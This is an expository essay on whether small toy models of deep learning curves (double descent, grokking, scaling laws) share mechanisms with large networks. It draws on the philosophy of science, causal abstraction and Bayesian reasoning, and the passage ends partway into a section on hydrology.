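# Reproducing a Deep Learning Phenomenon and Sharing Its Mechanism

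## The curves in question and the models used to explain them

In deep learning research, a toy model is a learning system kept small or simple so that researchers can work out its behaviour mathematically or inspect every part of it. They usually build one to explain a target model, which is a large or realistic neural network, such as one that recognises images or writes text. The argument usually relies on graphs of error against model size or training time. The target model's curve has an odd shape, the toy model reproduces it, and researchers propose that the toy model's workings also explain the target model's curve.

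Five patterns attract most of these explanations: double descent, loss plateaus, grokking, emergent abilities and power-law scaling. Describing them takes a little vocabulary.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small research network may have a few hundred thousand parameters, while GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce a prediction. Training is the search for parameter values that give good predictions on the training set, a collection of examples with known answers.

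The search uses a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. When the network predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training loss is the average over the training set. Test loss is the average over examples that the network never trained on, and it is the one people care about, because a network with enough parameters can memorise its training set.

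Nearly all networks train by some form of gradient descent, for which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of parameters, $t$ counts the steps, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ measures, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The rule therefore moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ controls how far. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, and one full pass through the set is called an epoch.

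The parameters start at random values. A random seed is the number that fixes a computer's random draws, including those starting values and usually the order of the examples. Training the same network on the same data with a different seed gives a slightly different run. Here, a phenomenon means a pattern that recurs when the seed changes, since a bump in a single run may be due to chance.

Many networks choose among a fixed list of answers: which of ten objects is in the picture, or which word comes next. For these, the last layer produces one raw score per possible answer. The scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers at all, negative ones included. A formula with the name softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

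$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three answers and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between logits.

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for such networks. For a single example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.41 if the first answer above is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the top-scoring answer is right. It is a cruder measure because it changes only when the top answer changes.

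### Directions in the data

Several of the toy models depend on how the data are spread out, which the covariance matrix describes. Suppose each example has two measurements, scaled so that each has a variance of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. The covariance matrix is then a two-by-two table with the variances, both 1, on the diagonal and the covariance, 0.9, in the other two cells. On a scatter plot, the examples form a long, thin cloud.

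The eigenvectors of the matrix are the axes of that cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its axis. In this example the eigenvalues are 1.9, along the line where both measurements rise together, and 0.1, along the line where one rises as the other falls. With a thousand measurements per example, there are a thousand such axes, all at right angles to one another. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on linear regression, treats the eigenvectors as the separate directions in which the training data vary. The examples differ a lot along a direction with a large eigenvalue, so they provide plenty of evidence about how the answer changes along it, but they provide little along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue, where they are nearly all alike.

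### Why anyone builds a toy model

The simplest toy model in this literature is linear regression, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. A deep linear network is more complex, keeping the stacked layers of a real network but removing the nonlinear operations between them. Simon and colleagues compare such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, which are simple enough to solve exactly and guide intuition about more complicated systems.

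A solved model gives a formula for the error, so a researcher can work out what happens when the noise doubles without running an experiment. Toy models also take little compute. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) plotted the test error of a regression with 1,000 inputs and could average each point over 50 trials, which would be impractical with a leading language model. Some toy models are real neural networks, but very small. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. One graphics processor is enough to repeat the work quickly. They could also look inside the networks, and found that some trained on clock-style addition, where the count returns to zero after the highest number, had arranged the numbers in a circle in their output layer.

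Researchers can inspect large networks too. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a deep network, and that the obstacle is its complexity. A toy model removes that complexity by leaving things out, sometimes important ones. One popular simplification treats the network as linear in its parameters, which makes training solvable but prevents the network from learning new internal features. Simon and colleagues note that the resulting theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

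### The five curves

These curves have different horizontal axes, so it helps to check the axis first. Loss plateaus and grokking appear within a single training run, and the axis shows training steps. In the standard plots of the other three, each point is a separately trained model, and the axis shows model size, amount of training data or computing budget. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) uses "learning curve" only for error against the amount of training data and "training curve" for error against training steps, but many papers use "learning curve" for both.

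In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly), then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one demonstration, they fitted models with increasing numbers of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and test error peaked at 10,000 features. They found the same pattern in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

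Double descent was observed long before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, which plotted it against the amount of data, and to a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990. In 2000, Robert Duin plotted it against the number of features, using real data. All of this work used linear methods.

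A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly moves, followed by a quick drop to a lower level. A run can have several, which makes the curve look like a staircase. The classic solved example of learning in stages is the deep linear network, whose training Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly in 2014. According to Simon and colleagues, that network learns the components of its task one after another, starting with the strongest.

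In grokking, a network fits its training data early, stays near chance on new examples for a long time, and then climbs to near-perfect test accuracy. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, a kind of remainder arithmetic on 97 symbols, with half of all possible equations used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly 1,000,000 steps to reach that level and showed very little sign of progress before step 100,000. They repeated their experiments with at least three random seeds, so the delay is not an accident of one run.

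It is less clear whether double descent and grokking matter outside the laboratory. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had not succeeded. The "target" for these two phenomena is therefore often itself a research network in a chosen setting, fairly different from the networks in commercial use.

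An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As scale increases, performance stays near the level of random guessing and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted this definition from a broader idea of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, which goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, jumped at 68 billion on the same test, so the threshold depends on more than the task. The definition is still in use, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which adds that the suddenness is in dispute.

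Power-law scaling is the smooth one. As data, model size or compute grows, test loss falls along a curve of the form

$$L(n) = a n^{-b} + c$$

where $n$ is the resource that is growing, $b$ is the scaling exponent and $c$ is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of $n$ gets below. Subtract the floor, plot both axes logarithmically, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope $-b$. Cortes and colleagues were already fitting power laws in 1994 to decide whether a neural network was worth training in full. Hestness and colleagues reported them across translation, language, image and speech tasks in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known version for language models in 2020.

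Viering and Loog report small exponents in Hestness and colleagues' work, from 0.07 to 0.35, so ten times the data cuts the error by about 15% at the low end and 55% at the high end. They also criticize these studies for not testing the power law against other formulas, and in 2021 they called it only a good candidate. Simon and colleagues are more confident that the pattern is real, but say that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

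### One peak in two models

Double descent is the plainest example of the inference from toy to target. Nakkiran's regression has 1,000 input numbers per example, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The test error is high with few examples and falls at first as more are added. It then rises to a sharp peak at exactly 1,000 examples, where there is one example for each adjustable weight, after which it falls for good. This experiment varies the amount of data rather than the model size, but the peak is the same one, because it occurs where the number of examples equals the number of weights, whichever of the two is varied.

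The deep network experiment comes from *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019). They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, from very narrow to full width on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and fell again. With correct labels, they also saw a peak on a harder set of photographs with a hundred classes and in transformers that translate between languages.

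Nakkiran and colleagues called a full understanding of the mechanisms behind the peak in deep networks an important open question. They noted that theorists had analysed an analogous peak in linear models, and said they believed that "similar mechanisms may be at work in deep neural networks". Later writing is often less cautious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a ResNet-18 and a linear model together and offers one explanation for linear models and neural networks "alike". The tutorial from ICLR Blogposts extends its intuition from linear regression to certain classes of deep network.

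They may well be right. But the regression has fixed inputs and a one-line algebraic solution, while the ResNet learns its own features over thousands of epochs. Theorists can trace the regression's peak to noise that the model has to fit along directions in which the training data barely vary. The shape of the ResNet's curve doesn't show whether a corresponding quantity exists inside the ResNet, or whether removing it would eliminate the peak. It is easy to make the same inference from a small model to a large one for the other four curves. When a toy model and a large network produce the same curve, what further evidence would show that they produce it in the same way?

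## What it means to share a mechanism

To decide whether a toy model and a large network produce a curve in the same way, researchers need a definition of "the same way". Philosophers of science have worked on such a definition for decades, mostly with examples from physics and neuroscience, and computer scientists have since formalized part of that work mathematically.

### Phenomenon, reproduction and mechanism

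A mechanism explains a phenomenon, which is different from the data. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) illustrates the difference with the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings vary because each one depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the observer's attention as well as on the lead. Those readings are the data. The phenomenon is the melting point itself, about 327 °C, which the experimenter estimates by averaging the readings. A theory of how lead atoms hold together could explain why lead melts at 327 °C, but not why one particular reading was slightly high.

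Bogen and Woodward expect a phenomenon to have "stable, repeatable characteristics" that several procedures can detect. In 1973, physicists found evidence of weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction, in bubble-chamber photographs at one laboratory and in the records of electronic detectors at another. An effect that appears with only one procedure may be an artefact of that procedure. In deep learning, the test errors from one training run are data, while the double descent peak, which recurs with new random seeds and in several kinds of model, is a phenomenon.

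A toy model reproduces the phenomenon when its output has the same shape as the target's, even if the two shapes have different causes.

A mechanism is the set of parts, quantities and causal steps that produce the phenomenon, described at a stated level of detail. For the peak in linear regression, a medium level of detail would include how noise turns into test error. The model needs very large weights to fit the noise along directions in which the training data barely vary, and these weights cause large errors on new examples. A programmer could describe the same events in more detail, as individual multiplications, and a manager might say only that there wasn't enough data.

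A toy model and its target share a mechanism when researchers can match the toy's causal quantities to quantities in the target so that changing a quantity in the toy and changing its counterpart in the target have matching effects. Most of the difficulty in this definition is in "matching effects".

### The nerve impulse

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) separates models that describe how a system behaves from models that explain it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles let astronomers predict where the planets would appear, but it doesn't explain why they move. People can multiply numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a conjecture about parts that could produce the phenomenon a "how-possibly model", and an account of the parts that do produce it a "how-actually model".

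A toy model of double descent starts out as a how-possibly model of the large network. Anyone can run the toy model and see that its mechanism can produce the curve.

Craver's main case comes from neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief spike in voltage with which a nerve cell signals. They had worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. Their central equation adds up the currents across the cell's membrane:

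$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

$V$ is the voltage, which they measured from its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The next two are the currents of potassium and sodium ions, and the last is a small leak of other ions. Each $G$ is a maximum conductance, which is how easily an ion can cross when the membrane is most open to it, and each bracket is the electrical force driving that ion. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ run from 0 to 1 and together set how much of the maximum is available at a given moment. In a spike, sodium conductance rises first and sodium flows in, which pushes the voltage up. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down.

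Hodgkin and Huxley measured the maximum conductances, but they chose the formulas for $n$, $m$ and $h$ to fit their data. They thought potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles in it had all moved into position. If each particle is in position with probability $n$, the probability that all four are is $n^4$. The finished equations gave the shape, size and speed of the spike with an accuracy that was new to physiology. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had imagined, since equations of a very different form would probably have done as well.

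Biologists now know that the ions pass through channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens and closes. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the discovery, notes that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never refer to channels. Craver quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille recalling that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that channels exist, and Roderick MacKinnon and coworkers crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. The picture of moving particles was partly right, because a potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, but they don't travel across the membrane.

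Craver concludes that the 1952 equations modelled the spike, but that biologists explained it only when they found the channels. Kaplan and Craver (2011) generalized this in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, arguing that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. For example, if a toy model's formula for test error contains the smallest eigenvalue of the data, the large network needs something that corresponds to that eigenvalue.

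Levy thinks, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, that Craver undersells the equations. Levy points out that in the sentence right after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley said they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability "are a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. Levy separates the question of what opens a single gate in the membrane from the question of how a great many gates together produce a spike. Hodgkin and Huxley knew little about the first, but for the second they needed only gates that are either open or closed, admit one kind of ion each, and act independently. With enough gates, the random openings average out into the smooth conductances in the equations.

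They also had some evidence for such gates. A rival account held that a carrier molecule ferried each ion across the membrane. This should have produced an electrical signal, but they couldn't detect one. Warming the axon changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates open faster without adding more of them. Later recordings from single channels showed currents switching on and off in steps, and hundreds of these recordings added together resembled the current of the whole cell. This confirmed the account of gates without anyone knowing the protein's structure.

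Levy seems right about the spike and Craver about the gates. Much of the dispute is therefore over which question the equations were supposed to answer. Both positions need more than a good fit to the data. The support for independent gates came from testing a rival and changing the temperature, and neither result depended on how closely the curve fit. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, and Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, go further and reject the mapping requirement itself, arguing that some models in neuroscience explain without meeting it.

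### Intervening on the toy and the target

In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation lets people work out how a system would behave if things had been different. Craver uses this idea as a test of causes. If X acts on Y within a mechanism, it should be possible to change Y by changing X. A rooster's body clock predicts the sunrise, but nobody can make the sun rise earlier by interfering with the rooster. An equation alone doesn't show which variable is the cause. A pendulum's length affects its period, and not the reverse, but people can use the same formula to calculate either one from the other.

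Craver also gives the example of Snell's law, which passes this test but leaves out why light bends when it enters glass. The law gives the angle at which light travels through the glass, and if an experimenter tilts the beam, it gives the correct new angle. A model can therefore respond correctly to changes in its inputs while the steps in between remain unknown.

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the intervention test. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one. A causal model here is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. To intervene is to override some of those equations and set the variables by hand. With the target as the detailed model and the toy as the simple one, the requirement for every allowed intervention $i$ is

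$$\tau\big(M_{\text{target}}(u, i)\big) = M_{\text{toy}}\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)$$

Here $u$ stands for background conditions, such as the random seed. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the target into a state of the toy, $\tau_U$ translates background conditions, and $\omega$ translates interventions. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the target, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the background conditions and the intervention first, then runs the toy with them, and must get the same result.

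Beckers and Halpern give the example of a vote with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The group model has only the vote totals of three groups of 33, and the voters within each group respond to the advertisements alike. A researcher can run an advertisement in the detailed model and add up the votes, or run it directly in the group model, and the totals agree. But changing one voter's mind has no clear counterpart in the group model, so the match doesn't cover that intervention.

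Whether one model passes as a simplification of another depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that if researchers can only observe, under a single set of background conditions, two completely unrelated models can each pass the weakest version of the test as a simplification of the other. A matching curve is a little better than observation alone, because researchers who widen a ResNet and retrain it do intervene, but they change only one setting.

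Two models can agree under several interventions and still have different causal structures. For example, suppose one pair of lamps is wired so that the second follows the first, while the lamps in another pair have separate switches. If a tester may switch only the first lamp of the wired pair and must always flip both switches of the other pair together, the two pairs behave identically, even though the first lamp controls the second only in the wired pair. Beckers and Halpern rule out such matches by making the translation of states determine the translation of interventions, so that switching one lamp in one pair has to correspond to switching just that lamp in the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states more generally that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models.

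Some interventions on a detailed description have no counterpart in a simpler one. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and then more simply by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting all three detailed quantities fixes both energies. Doubling the mass alone doubles both energies, but the resulting values depend on the velocity and height, so no single setting of the energies corresponds to it. The energy description still works for people who don't need to change the mass by itself. A claim that a toy model shares a network's mechanism should likewise specify which interventions it covers.

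Exact agreement is too much to expect from a real network. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) develops a version of causal abstraction that tolerates some error, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also allows for degrees of faithfulness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the practical aim for researchers who try to reverse-engineer large language models.

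The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Geiger's group with the first use of causal abstraction to interpret AI models, and describes their main tool, the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect it adds the first two before adding the third. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the internal activity that supposedly holds the first sum with the corresponding activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12.

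That experiment concerns the internals of a trained network. Toy models of learning curves mostly describe training itself, so an intervention there usually means changing something, such as the share of wrong labels, and training again.

### A spring and a circuit

A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit make a harder test of the definition. The circuit has a coil, which resists changes in current, and a capacitor, which stores charge. If friction and electrical resistance are negligible, the two systems obey

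$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx \qquad\text{and}\qquad L\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = -\frac{1}{C}\,q$$

where $x$ is the weight's distance from its resting position, $m$ its mass and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. In the circuit, $q$ is the charge on the capacitor, $L$ the inductance of the coil and $C$ the capacitance. These are the same equation with different letters. The weight bobs with a period of $2\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, and the charge sloshes back and forth with a period of $2\pi\sqrt{LC}$.

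A one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre has a period of 0.63 seconds. So does a circuit with a one-henry coil and a 0.01-farad capacitor. Doubling the mass multiplies the spring's period by the square root of 2, to 0.89 seconds, and doubling the inductance does the same to the circuit's. Position in the spring's equation corresponds to charge in the circuit's, velocity to current, mass to inductance, and stiffness to one divided by capacitance. Any change to a quantity in one equation has a counterpart in the other with the same effect.

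At this level of detail, the spring and the circuit share a mechanism. In each, something pulls the system back towards its resting point, and something else keeps it moving once it arrives, so it overshoots and the cycle repeats. They don't share a mechanism at the level of physical parts, because one contains stretched metal and the other a magnetic field. This difference matters when either system exceeds its limits. An overstretched spring deforms permanently, and too much charge can break down the insulation in a capacitor. The shared equation predicts neither failure, and knowing one system's limit doesn't help find the other's.

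We can say whether two systems share a mechanism only after choosing a level of detail. The answer is then a matter of fact, because matched changes to the two systems either have matching effects or they don't. An engineer who wants to set a circuit's timing can work from the equation, while a technician repairing a dead circuit has to know about its parts.

Toy models of deep learning usually resemble this case more than the vote with 99 voters. A linear regression is a separate system from a ResNet, not a summary of it in the way that group totals summarize votes. Researchers usually claim that the same simple causal story fits both. They can choose how abstract to make that story, and a vague enough one fits almost anything. "The model has too little data for its size" would link the regression to nearly every network that does badly on new examples. "The model fits noise along directions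 in which the training data barely vary" is more likely to be wrong but more useful, because it refers to quantities that researchers could look for in the ResNet and try to change.

### Grades of match

A toy model can resemble its target in several ways. For the regression and the ResNet, each kind of match would require the following.

| What matches | What it would require for double descent |
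|---|---|
| Shape | Test error rises to a peak and falls again in both |
| Numerical values | The regression's formula also gives the position and height of the ResNet's peak, with no refitting |
| Response to changes | Adding label noise raises both peaks by the same proportion |
| Internal quantities | The ResNet's own features contain directions that barely vary, and the peak shrinks when researchers remove the noise fitted along them |

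A match in shape is weak evidence, since many mechanisms can produce the same shape. Numerical agreement is more demanding, but Hodgkin and Huxley achieved it even though their picture of the particles was partly wrong. A toy model can also contain the right cause but get the numbers wrong because its builders simplified everything else. Craver notes that accuracy and explanatory power can vary independently. The definition of a shared mechanism depends on the last two rows of the table. A correct response to changes in the inputs isn't enough when the question is about the steps in between, as Snell's law illustrates.

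Sharing can also be partial, when a toy model contains one of several causes at work in the target. Levy describes a later relative of the Hodgkin-Huxley squid equations, the Connor-Stevens model, which represents neurons from gastropods such as snails and slugs. It keeps the original currents and adds another potassium current, which makes the spikes shorter and keeps the cell's firing rate from jumping suddenly near its threshold. Someone who used the squid equations as a toy model of the gastropod neuron would get the main causes of the spike right but the firing rate wrong.

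The same could be true of a learning curve. Suppose a network's test error peaks 10 percentage points above the rest of the curve, and wrong labels cause 6 of those points while something absent from the toy causes the other 4. Correcting the labels would remove the toy's peak completely but leave 4 points of the network's. The toy would then explain much of the network's peak, so it would be a mistake to reject it or to treat it as a complete explanation.

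Dividing up the peak like this works only if the effects add. If the network needs both causes to produce a peak, removing either one flattens the curve, so assigning each a share makes no sense. If either cause is enough alone, researchers could remove the toy's cause from the network and see no change. They might conclude that the network never had that cause, and would discover the mistake only by removing the other one too.

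## Why a matching curve is weak evidence

Written out in full, the argument from a toy model to its target has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The toy model produces curve C through mechanism M.
2. The target model produces curve C.
3. Therefore, the target model produces C through M.

Researchers can often prove the first premise, because they chose a toy model that they could solve. They can check the second by training the target several times. But the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. For example, thermometers in an electric kettle and in a pan of water over a campfire record the same curve, which climbs and then levels off at about 100 °C. The kettle heats its water by running a current through a metal element, which the campfire doesn't have.

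The argument would work if we added the premise that only M produces C in a system like the target. That may be true of some curves, but the toy model can't establish it, because showing that M produces C doesn't rule out other causes.

### How far a match should change someone's mind

An invalid argument can still provide evidence. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms that several diseases share, and they are often right. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of M after seeing C:

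$$P(M \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(C \mid M)\,P(M) + P(C \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

$P(M)$ is the prior, the probability of M before seeing the curve. $P(C \mid M)$ is the probability of seeing the curve if M operates in the target, and $P(C \mid \text{not } M)$ is the probability of seeing it if M does not.

Suppose a researcher gives a prior of 0.3 to the idea that noise fitted along thin directions in the data causes double descent in a large network. If it does, the chance of seeing a peak is 0.9. If it doesn't, something else still produces a peak with a chance of 0.6. Then

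$$P(M \mid C) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

The peak has raised the probability from 30% to 39%, so M is still more likely to be false than true.

Now suppose the researcher makes a different observation, which has a chance of 0.8 if M is at work and 0.05 if it isn't. Starting from the same prior, the probability of M rises to 0.24/0.275, or about 0.87. This observation is less likely under M than the peak is, but it is much better evidence because it would rarely occur without M. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 1.5 for the peak and 16 for this observation. The researcher would need about seven independent matches as weak as the peak to get the same effect.

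These numbers are invented. In practice, $P(C \mid \text{not } M)$ is the hardest to estimate. It is an average over every other mechanism that might be at work in the target, weighted by how plausible each one is, so estimating it well requires considering what those mechanisms are.

### What makes a curve easy to match

A double descent curve has only two turning points, and a power law has none. Shapes this simple are easy to produce, because many processes have outputs that rise and fall once or decline more and more slowly.

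Different shapes look alike when there is little data. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 random values each from a power law, an exponential (in which large values become rare much faster) and a log-normal (in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve). On logarithmic axes all three looked roughly straight, and with samples this small their statistical test typically couldn't rule out a power law for any of them. With larger samples, the test correctly rejected a power law for the exponential and log-normal data.

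Free parameters also make it easier for a model to match a curve. Clauset and colleagues point out that a family of curves with enough free parameters will almost always fit better than a power law. Someone building a toy model can similarly adjust its noise level, data and size until the desired feature appears.

Finally, researchers tend to publish the toy models that worked. Suppose they try 20 toy models, and each has a 10% chance of producing a peak for reasons unrelated to the target. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Readers who see only the successful model will find the match more impressive than they should.

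### Smooth averages of abrupt learners

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Imagine 100 rats learning to press a lever. A rat never presses the lever before discovering what it does, and always presses it afterwards. If one rat makes the discovery on each trial from 21 to 120, the group's average rate of pressing rises steadily from 0 to 100%. A theory in which every rat slowly strengthens a habit would match this average perfectly, but it would be wrong about every rat, because each one changed in a single trial.

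William Estes warned in 1956 that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts this warning and applies it to people learning rules. They may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the average at each stage mixes people who have the rule with people who don't. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals' records from several standard experiments. They found that many animals jumped from untrained to trained behaviour, and argued that the familiar gradual curve was an artefact of averaging. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, also concludes that group averages obscure how quickly many animals become experts.

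The individual curves are not always abrupt, however. The psychologist Harris followed Gallistel's suggestion and fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning when to approach a food dispenser. The responses often started late but then increased fairly gradually. A formula in which learning builds up from the start but affects behaviour only after crossing a threshold fitted each rat's responses as well as the formula Gallistel's group had suggested did. So even without averaging, a late start in behaviour need not mean a late start in learning.

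Averaging can also change one mathematical form into another. Suppose each person's memory decays exponentially, as $e^{-kt}$, where $t$ is time and $k$ is that person's rate of forgetting. If the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar{k}$, the group average is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kt}\,\frac{e^{-k/\bar{k}}}{\bar{k}}\,dk = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{k}t}$$

At long times, the group's average retention falls as $1/t$, which is a power law, even though each person forgets exponentially. If the mean forgetting rate is 1 per day, someone who forgets at that rate retains about 0.005% after ten days, while the group average is about 9% because nearly all of it comes from the slowest forgetters.

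Combining real data from many people can also hide the shape of each person's curve. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning skills. An exponential described more than 80% of the individuals better than a power function did, but averaging biased the results towards the power function. In the paper's own experiment, on the sense of balance, the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person separately, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one curve to all 921 measurements. Researchers who average language model results over random seeds have to watch for the same effect.

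### Many routes to a power law

Averaging is only one way to get a power law. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* describes several others, some about a century old.

One is preferential attachment, in which things that are already popular attract more attention. Suppose a new web page appears at each step and links to one existing page. With probability $\alpha$ it picks that page at random, and otherwise it favours pages in proportion to the links they already have. In the long run, pages with $j$ incoming links make up a fixed fraction $c_j$ of the total. Pages enter this group by gaining a link when they had $j-1$, and leave it by gaining another. Balancing the two flows gives, for large $j$,

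$$\frac{c_j}{c_{j-1}} \approx 1 - \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{j}$$

which is how a power law with exponent $(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ shrinks from one value of $j$ to the next. If half the links are random, the exponent is 3. Udny Yule used a similar argument in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera contain so many species. In 1955 Herbert Simon extended it to incomes, city sizes and the frequencies of words.

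Benoit Mandelbrot had already derived a power law for word frequencies from a different idea, efficient communication, in which common words should be short. If the $j$-th most common word has about $\log j$ letters, the language that conveys the most information per letter is one in which a word's frequency falls exponentially with its length. An exponential of a logarithm is a power, so frequency falls as a power of $j$. Simon and Mandelbrot argued about this in a journal for years, and Mitzenmacher quotes Simon dismissing Mandelbrot's last set of objections as "invalid", like the earlier ones.

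Small changes to such models can produce a log-normal instead, and the two are hard to tell apart. Mitzenmacher writes the logarithm of the log-normal's density as

$$\ln f(x) = -\frac{(\ln x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)\ln x + \text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$. The corresponding formula for a power law has no squared term. But when $\sigma$ is large, the squared term is small over a wide range, and the log-normal can look straight for several orders of magnitude.

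Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that researchers thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. They fitted a power law to the upper part of each data set, then generated artificial data from the fitted law to estimate how much samples from it would deviate by chance. Seven of the 24 data sets deviated too much to be consistent with a power law. The other 17 were consistent with one, but many were also consistent with alternatives such as the log-normal. Clauset and colleagues were fully convinced by only one data set, the frequency of words in English text.

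Simon and Mandelbrot explained that same curve in different ways. Even strong statistical evidence for a power law doesn't settle what produced it. These data sets record how often values of each size occur, whereas a neural scaling law relates loss to model size or the amount of data. But a straight line is no better a guide to mechanism there, because several mechanisms produce one in neural networks too.

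### One river, many models

In hydrology, the curve to match is usually a river's flow over time. *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis* (Beven, 2006) argues that hydrologists should take seriously the possibility that many different models are acceptable for the same river. Beven expects this because hydrological models have too many parameters for the available data to pin down. The term equifinality comes partly from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar hills and valleys.

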